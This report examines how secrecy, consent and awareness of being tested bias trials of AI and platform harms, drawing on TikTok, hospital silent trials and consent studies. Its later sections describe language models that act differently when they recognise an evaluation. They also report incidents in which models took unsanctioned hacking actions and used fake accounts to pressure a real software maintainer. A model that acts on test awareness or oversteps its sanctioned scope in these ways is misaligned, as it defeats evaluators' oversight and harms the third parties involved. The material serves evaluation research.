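TikTok's experiments were also secret, but their reported purpose was commercial. In 2021 the company changed its recommendation algorithm to show users fewer clusters of videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, describes a confidential company document from 2023, now under court seal, about the change. TikTok withheld the safeguard from a random 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, as a control group. One of them was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide within a month of being selected.

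TikTok had disclosed part of this in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021), which said the company was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. The post did not mention a control group. A user who read it could reasonably have assumed that everybody would get the new protection, when the company was deliberately withholding it from millions of people.

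The document says TikTok had to balance safety against its ability to measure the effect on "DAU (daily active users) and core metrics", so the reported measure was engagement. A randomised control group is also a good way to test whether a safeguard works, because the company can compare how many harmful videos each group sees. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for that result. There is still no public figure for how much the safeguard reduced harmful viewing.

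The document includes TikTok's review of the boy's account. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*, TikTok examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rules, and almost 10% broke them. This is strong evidence that the algorithm could fill a feed with such videos, but it does not show how common the problem was or what the boy would have seen with the safeguard switched on.

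Secrecy probably made the engagement figures more accurate. Users who discovered that they were in the control group might have used the app less in protest, and TikTok would have mistaken their anger for an effect of the older algorithm. But the company could have measured exposure to harmful videos from its own records, without asking users. A notice could still have changed that result, because what people watch influences what the algorithm recommends. Telling all users that a random group would receive the safeguard later, without saying who was in it, would at least have kept the two groups equally aware.

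The control group was also much larger than a safety comparison is likely to need. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a feed dominated by harmful videos. A control group of 1.5 million would contain about 1,500 such users, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5% of its value. A group of 15 million would narrow that to about 1.6%. The company's own review recommended a control group of under 1% of users and a test of seven days, compared with up to a year for the original. TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods.

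Secrecy inside TikTok may have made harm harder to notice, because staff who don't know that a safeguard is switched off for some users have little reason to look for harm among them. A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team, who worked there during the test, told Bloomberg he had not known about it. He thought the control group was too large and should not have included minors.

### The alleged placebo controls

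New York's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, safety controls that did nothing. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports on the parts of the complaint that a judge unsealed in October 2026. The claims have not yet been proved in court. One of the controls was "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations. Users in the placebo group allegedly believed that they had activated it, but their feeds stayed the same.

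According to the complaint, TikTok compared how long the two groups stayed on the app and how much advertising revenue they brought in. A product manager quoted in the complaint objected that the feature was meant to give people transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that in a court filing the company confirmed running tests in which some users may continue to receive "the original experience", but denied that these tests made the platform less safe for them. TikTok has therefore confirmed that it uses control groups in general, but not that it gave children a button that did nothing.

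If TikTok gave some users a reset button that didn't work, as alleged, the design had a scientific rationale. People who press a reset button may feel better about their feed, or use the app differently, just because they think they have taken control. A placebo separates this effect from the effect of new recommendations. Drug trials also use placebos, but they tell patients that they may receive one. TikTok could have given a similar warning without revealing who had the working button.

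A warning like that could have skewed the results. Users who doubted that the button worked might have pressed it again or left the app, and later users, who had received no warning, would not have shared that doubt. But the warning would mostly have skewed the engagement figures. To learn whether the button protected people from videos they had asked not to see, the company needed to count those videos. The complaint, as reported, describes no such measurement.

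### Cars that appear to have no driver

A company that tests a self-driving car can't hide the car, but it can choose whether to mark it as automated. Researchers have hidden human drivers in cars to study how people react to self-driving cars. This reverses the deception on Reddit, since people think they are dealing with an AI when a human is in control.

In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a car's driver as an empty seat. They observed 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk or traffic circle, and interviewed people afterwards. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, yet they dealt with the car smoothly unless it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. This proof of concept was too small to reveal rare but dangerous reactions, such as someone jumping out to test the brakes.

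Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues made a more direct comparison in a 2018 experiment on a closed road. Their 24 participants encountered an ordinary car and one that a passenger secretly steered with a joystick while a fake driver sat at the wheel. In some runs, the car carried "self-driving" signs. The researchers found no significant difference in the smallest gap at which participants would cross, or in the stress they reported. Most participants still said that the car's appearance had influenced them. Relying on these accounts alone would have made the signs seem much more important than the crossing decisions suggest.

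The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only about half of them believed the car was ever driving itself, which would also have weakened any reaction to the signs. And all of them knew they were in an experiment, so they may have crossed more carefully in front of every car.

Other drivers may react to a marked automated car in opposite ways that cancel out on average. In a field experiment that Zhao and colleagues published in 2020, drivers who trusted the technology tended to follow a recognisable automated car more closely, while sceptics kept a larger distance. A company that looked only at the average gap might conclude that marking the car had no effect, even though the drivers who followed more closely had become more likely to hit it from behind.

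Unmarked cars give better safety evidence when the system will later go into cars that look like any other. If a robotaxi will carry a logo and visible sensors, other road users will recognise it in ordinary use, so a trial with disguised cars would not measure how they behave around it.

### Facial recognition with public signs

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition in public between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned the faces of people walking past, and software alerted officers when a face seemed to match someone on a watchlist. The police put up signs and handed out leaflets, so people who noticed them had a chance to avoid the cameras.

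Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex observed six of these trials and published an independent report in 2019. They criticised the police for treating people who avoided the cameras as suspicious, because people cannot freely refuse to take part if refusing attracts police attention. At a trial in Romford in January 2019, officers stopped a man who had covered his face as he passed the cameras. After an angry exchange, they fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

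Incidents like this prove that some people reacted to the cameras, but not how many. Officers can easily notice a man who covers his face in front of them, but the data don't include people who read the sign from across the road and take another street. People wanted by the police have the most reason to do that.

Fussey and Murray could verify only 8 of 42 matches as correct, but a figure like this can make the software look worse than it is if wanted people avoid the cameras. Suppose a camera would normally produce ten correct alerts and ten false ones in a day. If half of the wanted people avoid it, it will produce five correct alerts and still about ten false ones. The share of correct alerts falls from a half to about a third, although the software recognises faces as well as before.

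The police also added staff members' faces to a test watchlist and had them walk past the cameras. This is a good way to measure recognition, since the police know who should trigger an alert, but the staff had no reason to avoid the cameras. If the software recognises seven out of ten people who pass, and half of the wanted people stay away, it will find only about a third of the wanted people who would otherwise have walked past.

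A secret trial would have missed this avoidance and overestimated how many wanted people the police would find. British police forces still put up signs when they use live facial recognition, so avoidance is part of the conditions a trial should reproduce. The open trials reproduced those conditions, but to measure avoidance, the police would have needed to count the people who turned away before reaching the cameras.

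## Logs, silent trials and the people a consented sample leaves out

AI systems record much of what people do with them, so a developer can often study harm without an observer or a questionnaire. People are unlikely to react to a record they are not thinking about. But each kind of record leaves out some of the harm, and if the developer needs consent to use the records, the sample can also leave out the people who suffer most of the harm.

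### Logs of ordinary use

A usage log stores what people typed, what the system answered and what they did next. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains how hospitals can use such logs when an AI drafts messages or notes for clinicians. The software records whether the clinician accepted the draft, what she changed and how long she took. If clinicians keep deleting the same kind of sentence, the developer can spot the fault without asking anyone.

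A draft that nobody edited is harder to interpret, because it may have been correct or the clinician may not have read it properly. Edits can mislead too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI and human staff extracted the same quality measures from hospital records. The humans were wrong in nearly half of their disagreements with the AI. A developer who counted every disagreement as an AI error would have almost doubled the AI's apparent error count, so somebody has to check who was right.

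Chatbot companies have far more conversations than their staff could read, and many users would not want staff to read them. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, deals with both problems. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. Clio also discards groups below a minimum size to protect the people in them, so safety researchers could miss a new kind of failure that at first occurs in only a handful of conversations.

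Automated analysis can also estimate how common a problem is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. When a problem is this rare, small classification errors matter a lot. Suppose 15 users in 10,000 really have such conversations, and the software finds 12 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It will flag about 22 people, nearly half of them wrongly. If the company adjusts the software between two versions of the chatbot, a change in the count may come from that adjustment rather than from the chatbot.

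Logs also record only what happens on the platform. A user who stops writing in the middle of a crisis may have recovered, gone to hospital or switched to another company's chatbot, and the log looks the same in each case.

### Incident reports

Reports from users, staff or the police can cover harm that happens off the platform. But somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with the AI and report it. Reporting works well for a car crash but badly for a user who slowly becomes more isolated.

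Comparisons are difficult when two groups report under different rules. In the United States, companies must report crashes involving their self-driving cars to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The human figures include an allowance for injury crashes missing from police records, which official estimates put at about a third of all injury crashes. Without it, the reduction would be about 88%, so the allowance makes little difference here, though it would matter much more if the two crash rates were close.

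### Phased releases

Companies rarely give a new version to everyone at once, so for a time some users have it and others don't. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers make too little use of these staggered releases. The company is already creating the comparison, so studying it takes little extra work, and the people in it are ordinary users instead of volunteers.

Suppose incidents fall from 60 to 45 per 10,000 sessions in a region that receives the new version, and from 60 to 55 in a region that is still waiting. The fall in the second region suggests that something else, such as the season, accounts for 5 of the 15 fewer incidents in the first, which leaves 10 for the new version. This assumes that without the new version, incidents would have fallen equally in both regions. That is more plausible if server capacity determines which region goes first than if paying subscribers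 or keen volunteers go first.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a staggered release of an AI assistant to customer-support staff, using data on 5,172 workers. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and customers asked for a manager less often. The study mainly measured productivity, but a company could count wrong refunds or serious complaints in the same way.

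A phased release is harder to interpret if the system changes along the way. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found that a publicly available model began refusing many more requests while the team was still planning its experiment. If such a change reaches every user at once, the comparison can remain fair, but it no longer describes one fixed system.

### When the test group is too small

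A comparison can also mislead because most people still have the old version. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe this problem at the games platform Roblox. Suppose a share ρ of users has the new version. Zheng and Zhao define the bias as

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*.

Here τ_exp(ρ) is the difference between the two versions during the test. The company wants to know τ*, the difference between a platform where everyone has the new version and one where everyone has the old one, after people and software have adjusted to each.

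During a small test of a new recommendation algorithm, creators still design their content for the old one, and the new one learns mostly from data that the old one produced. A recommendation to play a multiplayer game may fail because too few other users have received it. The old algorithm runs under nearly normal conditions, so the test usually favours it.

In one of the paper's two examples, the company redesigned the thumbnails in its recommendations and released the redesign in two phases. Tests before each launch found no significant effect on the main business measures, but analyses after each launch found an improvement. Creators had updated their images to suit the new format, which may explain the difference. In the other example, changes to the ranking algorithm showed small gains in the tests and larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao do not say how large these gains were, and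 other changes after the launches may have contributed to the later gains.

They studied business results, not harm, and the bias could make a new version look safer than it would be after full release. Suppose a new algorithm rewards videos about extreme dieting. Creators have little reason to make more of these videos while only 1% of users have the algorithm, but they do once everybody has it. The test might find 50 harmful recommendations per 10,000 with the new version and 60 with the old one, even though the new version would produce 70 after full release. Likewise, people who look for ways around a chatbot's safeguards may not bother with a version that few users can reach.

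Keeping the trial secret does not solve this problem, because the size of the test group causes it. Zheng and Zhao recommend a stage in which each version goes to half of users, so that the company can see whether the effect grows with the size of the group. They also suggest training each version only on data from its own users, which is fairer but can be very expensive. A small holdback after launch, like TikTok's, has the opposite problem, because its users have the old algorithm on a platform that has adjusted to the new one.

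### Silent trials in hospitals

Researchers can check the hidden output of a silent trial against what later happened to the patients or what experts judged. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a six-month silent trial in 2024 of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026), the trial covered 1,052 admissions. Hiding the predictions mattered because a doctor who saw an estimate of four days might plan to send the child home on day four, making the estimate come true.

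Silent trials can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. The system in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Over three months in 2025, it processed 884 new notes. It matched human reviewers on the severity of the side effects in 62% of the notes, and on whether the treatment had caused them in 87%. Overall, it performed worse than on older records, which the researchers attribute to changes in the patients and in how staff wrote their notes.

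The outcome researchers check the AI against may depend on people's decisions. *The silent trial* (2022) tested a model for detecting blocked kidneys in ultrasound images, and counted a blockage as real if the patient had surgery. Surgeons and patients differ in when they choose to operate. If the model correctly identified a blockage but the surgeon preferred to wait, the trial counted it as a false alarm.

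A more serious limitation of silent trials is that nobody responds to the output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a silent trial that eliminated the risk of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. This protected patients during the trial, but it also meant the trial could not measure how often radiologists would accept a wrong result.

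*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) suggests how much a silent trial can miss. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics where staff could see an AI's advice, and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). A silent trial could also have found these recommendations, but it could not have shown that 67 of them appeared in the clinicians' final notes, or that in 118 encounters the final notes no longer contained a risk present in the clinician's first version. Whether the AI makes care safer depends on these last two figures and on how serious each risk was. The records do not show what happened to the patients.

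An AI's accuracy becomes harder to measure once hospital staff can see its output. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that if an alert leads staff to prevent an emergency, the alert looks like a false alarm. Hospitals therefore need a silent trial to measure errors and a live one to measure harm. Live evidence is rare. HealthDay (2026) reports that of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

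A chatbot company could run a silent trial by having a new model answer users' messages without showing users its answers. The trial can test only one reply at a time, because the user's next message responds to what the old model wrote. The company could catch a dangerous answer to a single question, but not flattery that gradually strengthens a false belief over fifty messages.

### Who is missing when records need consent

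Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users have 20 incidents per 10,000 sessions, and the other 20%, perhaps people who turn to it in a crisis, have 120. If everyone uses it equally often, the true rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 40 per 10,000 sessions.

Now suppose the company may analyse only the logs of people who agree, and the second group agrees half as often as the first. For every 80 people from the first group, the sample contains 10 from the second instead of 20. The measured rate is (80 × 20 + 10 × 120) / 90, or about 31, which is more than a fifth too low even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

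Randomly assigning versions to the people who consent does not solve this. If a new version halves incidents in the second group and has no effect in the first, the true rate falls by 12, from 40 to 28. Among people who consented, it falls by only about 7, from 31 to 24. The comparison is fair for the people in the trial but underestimates the benefit for everyone else.

Real differences between patients who enroll and those who do not can be much larger. The Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network originally asked patients or their families for written consent. Tu and colleagues (2004) found that 6.9% of the patients who enrolled died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not. About half of eligible patients enrolled, so the death rate among all of them was roughly 14%, twice the rate in the consented records. The difference could arise without any refusals, since a patient who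 arrives unconscious or dies within hours cannot sign a form. According to *Ethical issues in implementation research*, the Canadian researchers spent a quarter of their budget to enroll that many patients. The registry later stopped asking for written consent and used de-identified records under a waiver.

A more recent study, *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026), followed 2,202 men who were due for a first prostate biopsy at a veterans' hospital in North Carolina. The researchers asked for written consent to a separate study, which 1,238 men gave, but they could use everyone's medical charts regardless. The biopsy found cancer in 58% of the men who consented and 69% of those who did not. The separate study involved giving blood and filling in questionnaires, so a request to use records alone might have produced a smaller gap.

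The table shows how far the consented records would have misled researchers in these two studies and in a New Zealand breast cancer registry.

| Outcome | Consented | Did not consent | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital after a stroke, Canada | 6.9% | 21.7% | about 14% |
| Cancer found at first biopsy, North Carolina | 58% | 69% | 63% |
| Breast cancer that had already spread, New Zealand | 3% | 13% | about 4% |

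The New Zealand registry had the smallest error because about 90% of its patients with invasive cancer consented. Some of those who did not consent may never have received the form. The registry's figures come from *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of 15 studies in which researchers wanted to reuse health records.

In the studies that required people to opt in, 84% agreed on average, but the rate ranged from 19% to 99%, and two large American studies supplied two thirds of the people. The best evidence on the effect of the consent procedure itself is a randomised Australian study of vaccine safety. The researchers could use the records of 21% of children when mothers had to opt in and 96% when mothers had to opt out.

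The direction of the bias is hard to predict. De Man and colleagues found that people who opted in tended to have more education and higher incomes, but differences in age were inconsistent. The Canadian and American patients who consented were healthier than the rest. *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 Swiss hospital patients, found that the 36% who had consented were older and had more illnesses, including more cancer and heart disease, but were less likely to have dementia or a drug problem. A trial of a medical chatbot with a sample like this might overstate how often the chatbot gives bad advice about heart medicines and understate how often it harms people with an addiction.

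### An AI trial that people did not want to join

METR, which evaluates AI models, had a similar problem when it measured how much AI speeds up experienced software developers (METR, 2026). It randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task they submitted. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second study that August, but by then more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI. One earlier participant wanted to help but said they really liked using AI.

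Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. The study therefore lost the keenest users and the tasks where AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

The second study had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the newcomers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, but considers the data only very weak evidence of its size.

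Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. When developers drop tasks because of the random draw, the tasks done with and without AI are no longer alike, whereas holding back a task before the draw leaves the comparison fair for the tasks that remain.

METR was measuring productivity, but a safety trial could lose participants in the same way. Suppose a company wants to know whether a companion chatbot makes people lonelier, and asks for volunteers who might be randomly assigned to give it up for a month. The most dependent users would be the most likely to refuse. The company couldn't solve this by running the trial in secret, because people would notice that their chatbot was gone.

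### Why selection and reactivity need different remedies

*When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, a systematic review, found that some researchers did not ask for consent because they feared that certain groups would refuse (selection), and others because they feared that people would act differently if they knew what the study was for (reactivity).

A trial can change users' behaviour without having a consent-selected sample, and the reverse is also possible. If a company announces a trial and analyses everyone's logs, there is no consent selection, but users may become more careful. If it analyses only the logs of users who consented three years ago and have forgotten about it, few will react, but the sample may still be unusual. Hiding the hypothesis or waiting for people to get used to the trial may reduce their reaction, but it does not correct the selection.

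A company can reduce selection bias by making it easier to say yes. In the studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, 57% of people agreed when researchers asked by post and 86% when they asked in person or by telephone, though the studies differed in many other ways that may explain part of the gap. Postal studies that sent reminders had higher consent rates than those that did not. An opt-out procedure usually has a larger effect, but it enrolls people who may never have read the notice.

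The company can also correct the result by weighting each group by its share of all users. If it knows that crisis users make up 20% of all users, it can combine the two groups' rates in that proportion and recover the true rate of 40 incidents per 10,000 sessions. This works only if the crisis users who consent resemble those who refuse. If those who consent have a rate of 80 instead of 120, the corrected rate is 32, barely better than the uncorrected rate would have been if they had a rate of 120.

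The prostate study suggests that this assumption can easily fail. Before any adjustment, the odds of cancer among men who consented were 0.61 times the odds among those who did not. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, race, blood tests and other characteristics, the gap widened, with a ratio of 0.41. Its exact size is doubtful, because separate analyses gave 0.78 for Black men and 0.53 for the others, and a combined figure would normally lie between the two. But none of these analyses removed the gap. The men who consented differed in some way that their charts did not record, and a chatbot company usually knows much less about its users than a hospital does about its patients.

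## When the AI model can tell that it is on trial

A language model's output depends on everything in its input, including anything that makes the input look like a test. A trial can therefore mislead even if every user behaves normally. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation Faking* that training data can contain examples of people adapting to evaluation, such as students guessing what an examiner wants. A model may reproduce that pattern without intending to mislead.

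### How a model could learn of a trial

The most direct way for a model to receive notice of a trial is through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before each conversation. If a clinic writes there that its assistant is part of a pilot study, the model receives the notice even if no patient does. An assistant with a memory may have access to records of earlier tests. Artificial details, such as a made-up company named in a request, can also signal a trial. Public documents about a trial can reach a model through a web search or later training.

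A company can tell every user about a trial and still give the model the same instructions as in ordinary use. A pop-up on a user's screen does not enter the model's input unless the company adds it or the user mentions it.

A public announcement could weaken this separation. It probably wouldn't reach the model being tested through its training data, because the company has usually finished training that model by then. Later trials are at greater risk, because the company may train its next model on documents about this trial.

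Even a model trained on such documents needs some way to distinguish trial sessions from ordinary ones. Let *p*(trial) be the share of trial sessions that the model treats as a test, *p*(use) the same share in ordinary use, and *d* the change in the incident rate when it does so. If *d* is the same in both settings, the bias in the measured rate is

(*p*(trial) − *p*(use)) × *d*.

Suppose a model causes 40 incidents per 10,000 sessions when it doesn't think it is being tested, and 20 when it does. If it thinks so in 30% of trial sessions and 5% of ordinary ones, the trial will show 34 incidents per 10,000 sessions, while ordinary use will produce 39. A general statement that the company runs trials should raise both percentages by about the same amount, which would leave that gap unchanged. A document that gives a trial's dates or exact wording could raise the percentage in trial sessions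 alone, which would widen the gap.

The information evaluators give a model can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its model Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

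### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a set of 746, of which 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. It then calculated how likely each model was to rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. These probabilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

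Asking a model about tests may make it more likely to answer "test". This does not affect the score if it happens equally with test and non-test transcripts, because the score depends on how well the model separates the two. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked.

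How realistic a test seems can also depend partly on which model wrote the replies in its transcripts. In a comparison of six models, all six rated the conversations with replies written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in ratings.

These results are mainly a warning about benchmarks. Conversations in a field trial come from real users with real needs, so they should be much harder to distinguish from ordinary use, unless the company adds a cue such as a line in the system prompt.

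How often models mention tests in their written reasoning depends heavily on the task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such mentions extremely rare. Mentions can be common in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. All these rates are lower limits on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

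### Notices and memories of past tests

A model's recognition that it is on trial biases the trial only if it changes what the model does. Fan and colleagues sent models harmful requests inside a role-play designed to get around refusals, and varied the rest of the input. The table gives the share of safe responses for five of the 17 models.

| Model | No cue | Background on AI testing | Full notice of the test | Prompt to consider whether this is a test | Same prompt, plus records of recent tests |
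|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 49% | 100% | 62% | 93% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 1% | 78% | 6% | 92% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 17% | 40% | 43% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 2% | 34% | 2% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 7% | 10% | 5% | 23% |

The background text made little difference. It explained why AI safety tests matter and how society sees them, the kind of information a model could learn from the web. The full notice had a large effect on most of these models, but it also described the test's theme, the performance measures and the possible consequences. It therefore disclosed the hypothesis as well as the test, and a notice saying only that a trial is under way might have a much smaller effect.

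A model could recognise the test and still answer unsafely. With the full notice, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the test in 80% of its responses but answered safely in only 34%. With records of recent tests, it mentioned the test in 92% and answered safely in 7%. Llama 3.3 never mentioned a test when it had the records, yet its safe responses rose from 5% to 23%. It may have recognised the test without mentioning it, or it may only have imitated refusals in the records.

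Fan and colleagues also added a false statement that no test was taking place. When DeepSeek-V3 had records of recent tests, this statement lowered its share of safe responses from 93% to 74%, still above the 62% it reached without the records. So a developer can't assume that such a statement will restore ordinary behaviour.

### Changing test awareness inside a model

A notice gives a model information beyond the fact that it is being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tried to change test awareness without changing the input. Their paper, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, appeared at NeurIPS as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*.

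The researchers began with 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair differed only in that one named a plausible website or organisation and the other an obviously fictitious one. A language model marked the passages where the tested model, in its reasoning, treated the request as a test. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognise such passages from the tested model's internal activity, and it was right 93–95% of the time.

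The classifier also gave them a direction associated with test awareness in that internal activity. They could raise or lower awareness by adding this direction to selected weights or subtracting it from them. In QwQ-32B, 18% of responses originally showed test awareness. The edits raised this to 58% or lowered it to under 1%.

Next they asked each model to use a software tool for harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university. The table shows how often each model complied.

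| Model | Awareness turned down | Unmodified | Awareness turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

Two of the models were more willing to do harm when they were aware of being tested, perhaps because a forged document in a test hurts nobody. All three unmodified models were also more willing when the tasks involved a fictitious university, and QwQ-32B carried out 69.7% of them. A test that looks artificial can therefore make a model seem more dangerous than it is, whereas the full notice in Fan and colleagues' experiment made models seem safer.

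Test awareness also changed which model looked safer. Qwen3 carried out more harmful tasks than QwQ when awareness was turned down, but fewer than half as many as QwQ when it was turned up. Separability fails badly here, and a developer choosing the safer model would choose differently depending on how much the test looked like a test.

One caveat to these figures is that editing a model's weights may change more than its test awareness. Both edits raised Qwen3's rate, which is hard to explain by awareness alone. Abdelnabi and Salem also found no significant change in harmful compliance on two other sets of requests, though they suspected that their automated judge had missed partial refusals. All three models are also small by current standards.

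Other evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites one study that found little effect when reasoning models mention being tested, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A developer therefore can't infer the size or direction of a change in behaviour from a high recognition rate, and needs to measure the change directly.

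### When a test involved real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it targeted as simulated.

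AISI then examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code, using a program to simulate the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real.

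After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually stated, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they stated, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

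A model's answer to "Is this real?" is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. Its remarks about simulation may not show why it behaves as it does, either. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was justifying what it was already doing. The replays were simulations, so the model may have responded to signs of that, but the researchers doubt this explains their main findings about Mythos 5.

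They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. These later models also showed much more awareness that the challenge might be an alignment test, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

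GPT-6 Astra's result may be wrong in the other direction, because the model might attack less often if the targets were real. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the output from its software tools was fabricated.

### Tests built from real conversations

Building a test from ordinary use can make it harder to recognise. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI researchers that takes a real conversation, removes the chatbot's last reply and has another model write a new one. The user wrote their messages before the test existed, so announcing the test cannot have changed them.

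*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four production deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates observed after the release of several GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a stronger check than asking whether a test looks realistic, because a realistic-looking test can still predict badly. The paper also analyses cases where the method failed.

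Real conversations remove the artificial requests but leave other gaps:

- The earlier replies still come from another model. Li and colleagues found that differences in how test-like the conversations seemed persisted even after a new model had rewritten up to nine of the final messages.
- The sample omits some kinds of use. The forecasting study excluded conversations with file attachments, and its results best represent the traffic that remained after filtering.
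- An AI agent that sends emails or edits files needs something to act on. Researchers have to simulate those surroundings, which is where GPT-6 Astra so often described its results as fabricated.

A carefully built simulation can still be convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish simulated runs from real deployment data. That result covers the models of early 2026, and researchers would need to repeat the check for each new one. Even a perfect simulation, like a silent trial, would measure only the model's part of the harm.

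### How far the comparison with people holds

Some findings about people who are being watched probably apply to models. Refusing harmful requests is as clear a norm for a safety-trained model as hand cleaning is for a nurse, and both may follow the norm more closely when something suggests that someone is checking. In both cases, a notice that they are being observed can change how often the norm is followed, as well as comparisons between those rates.

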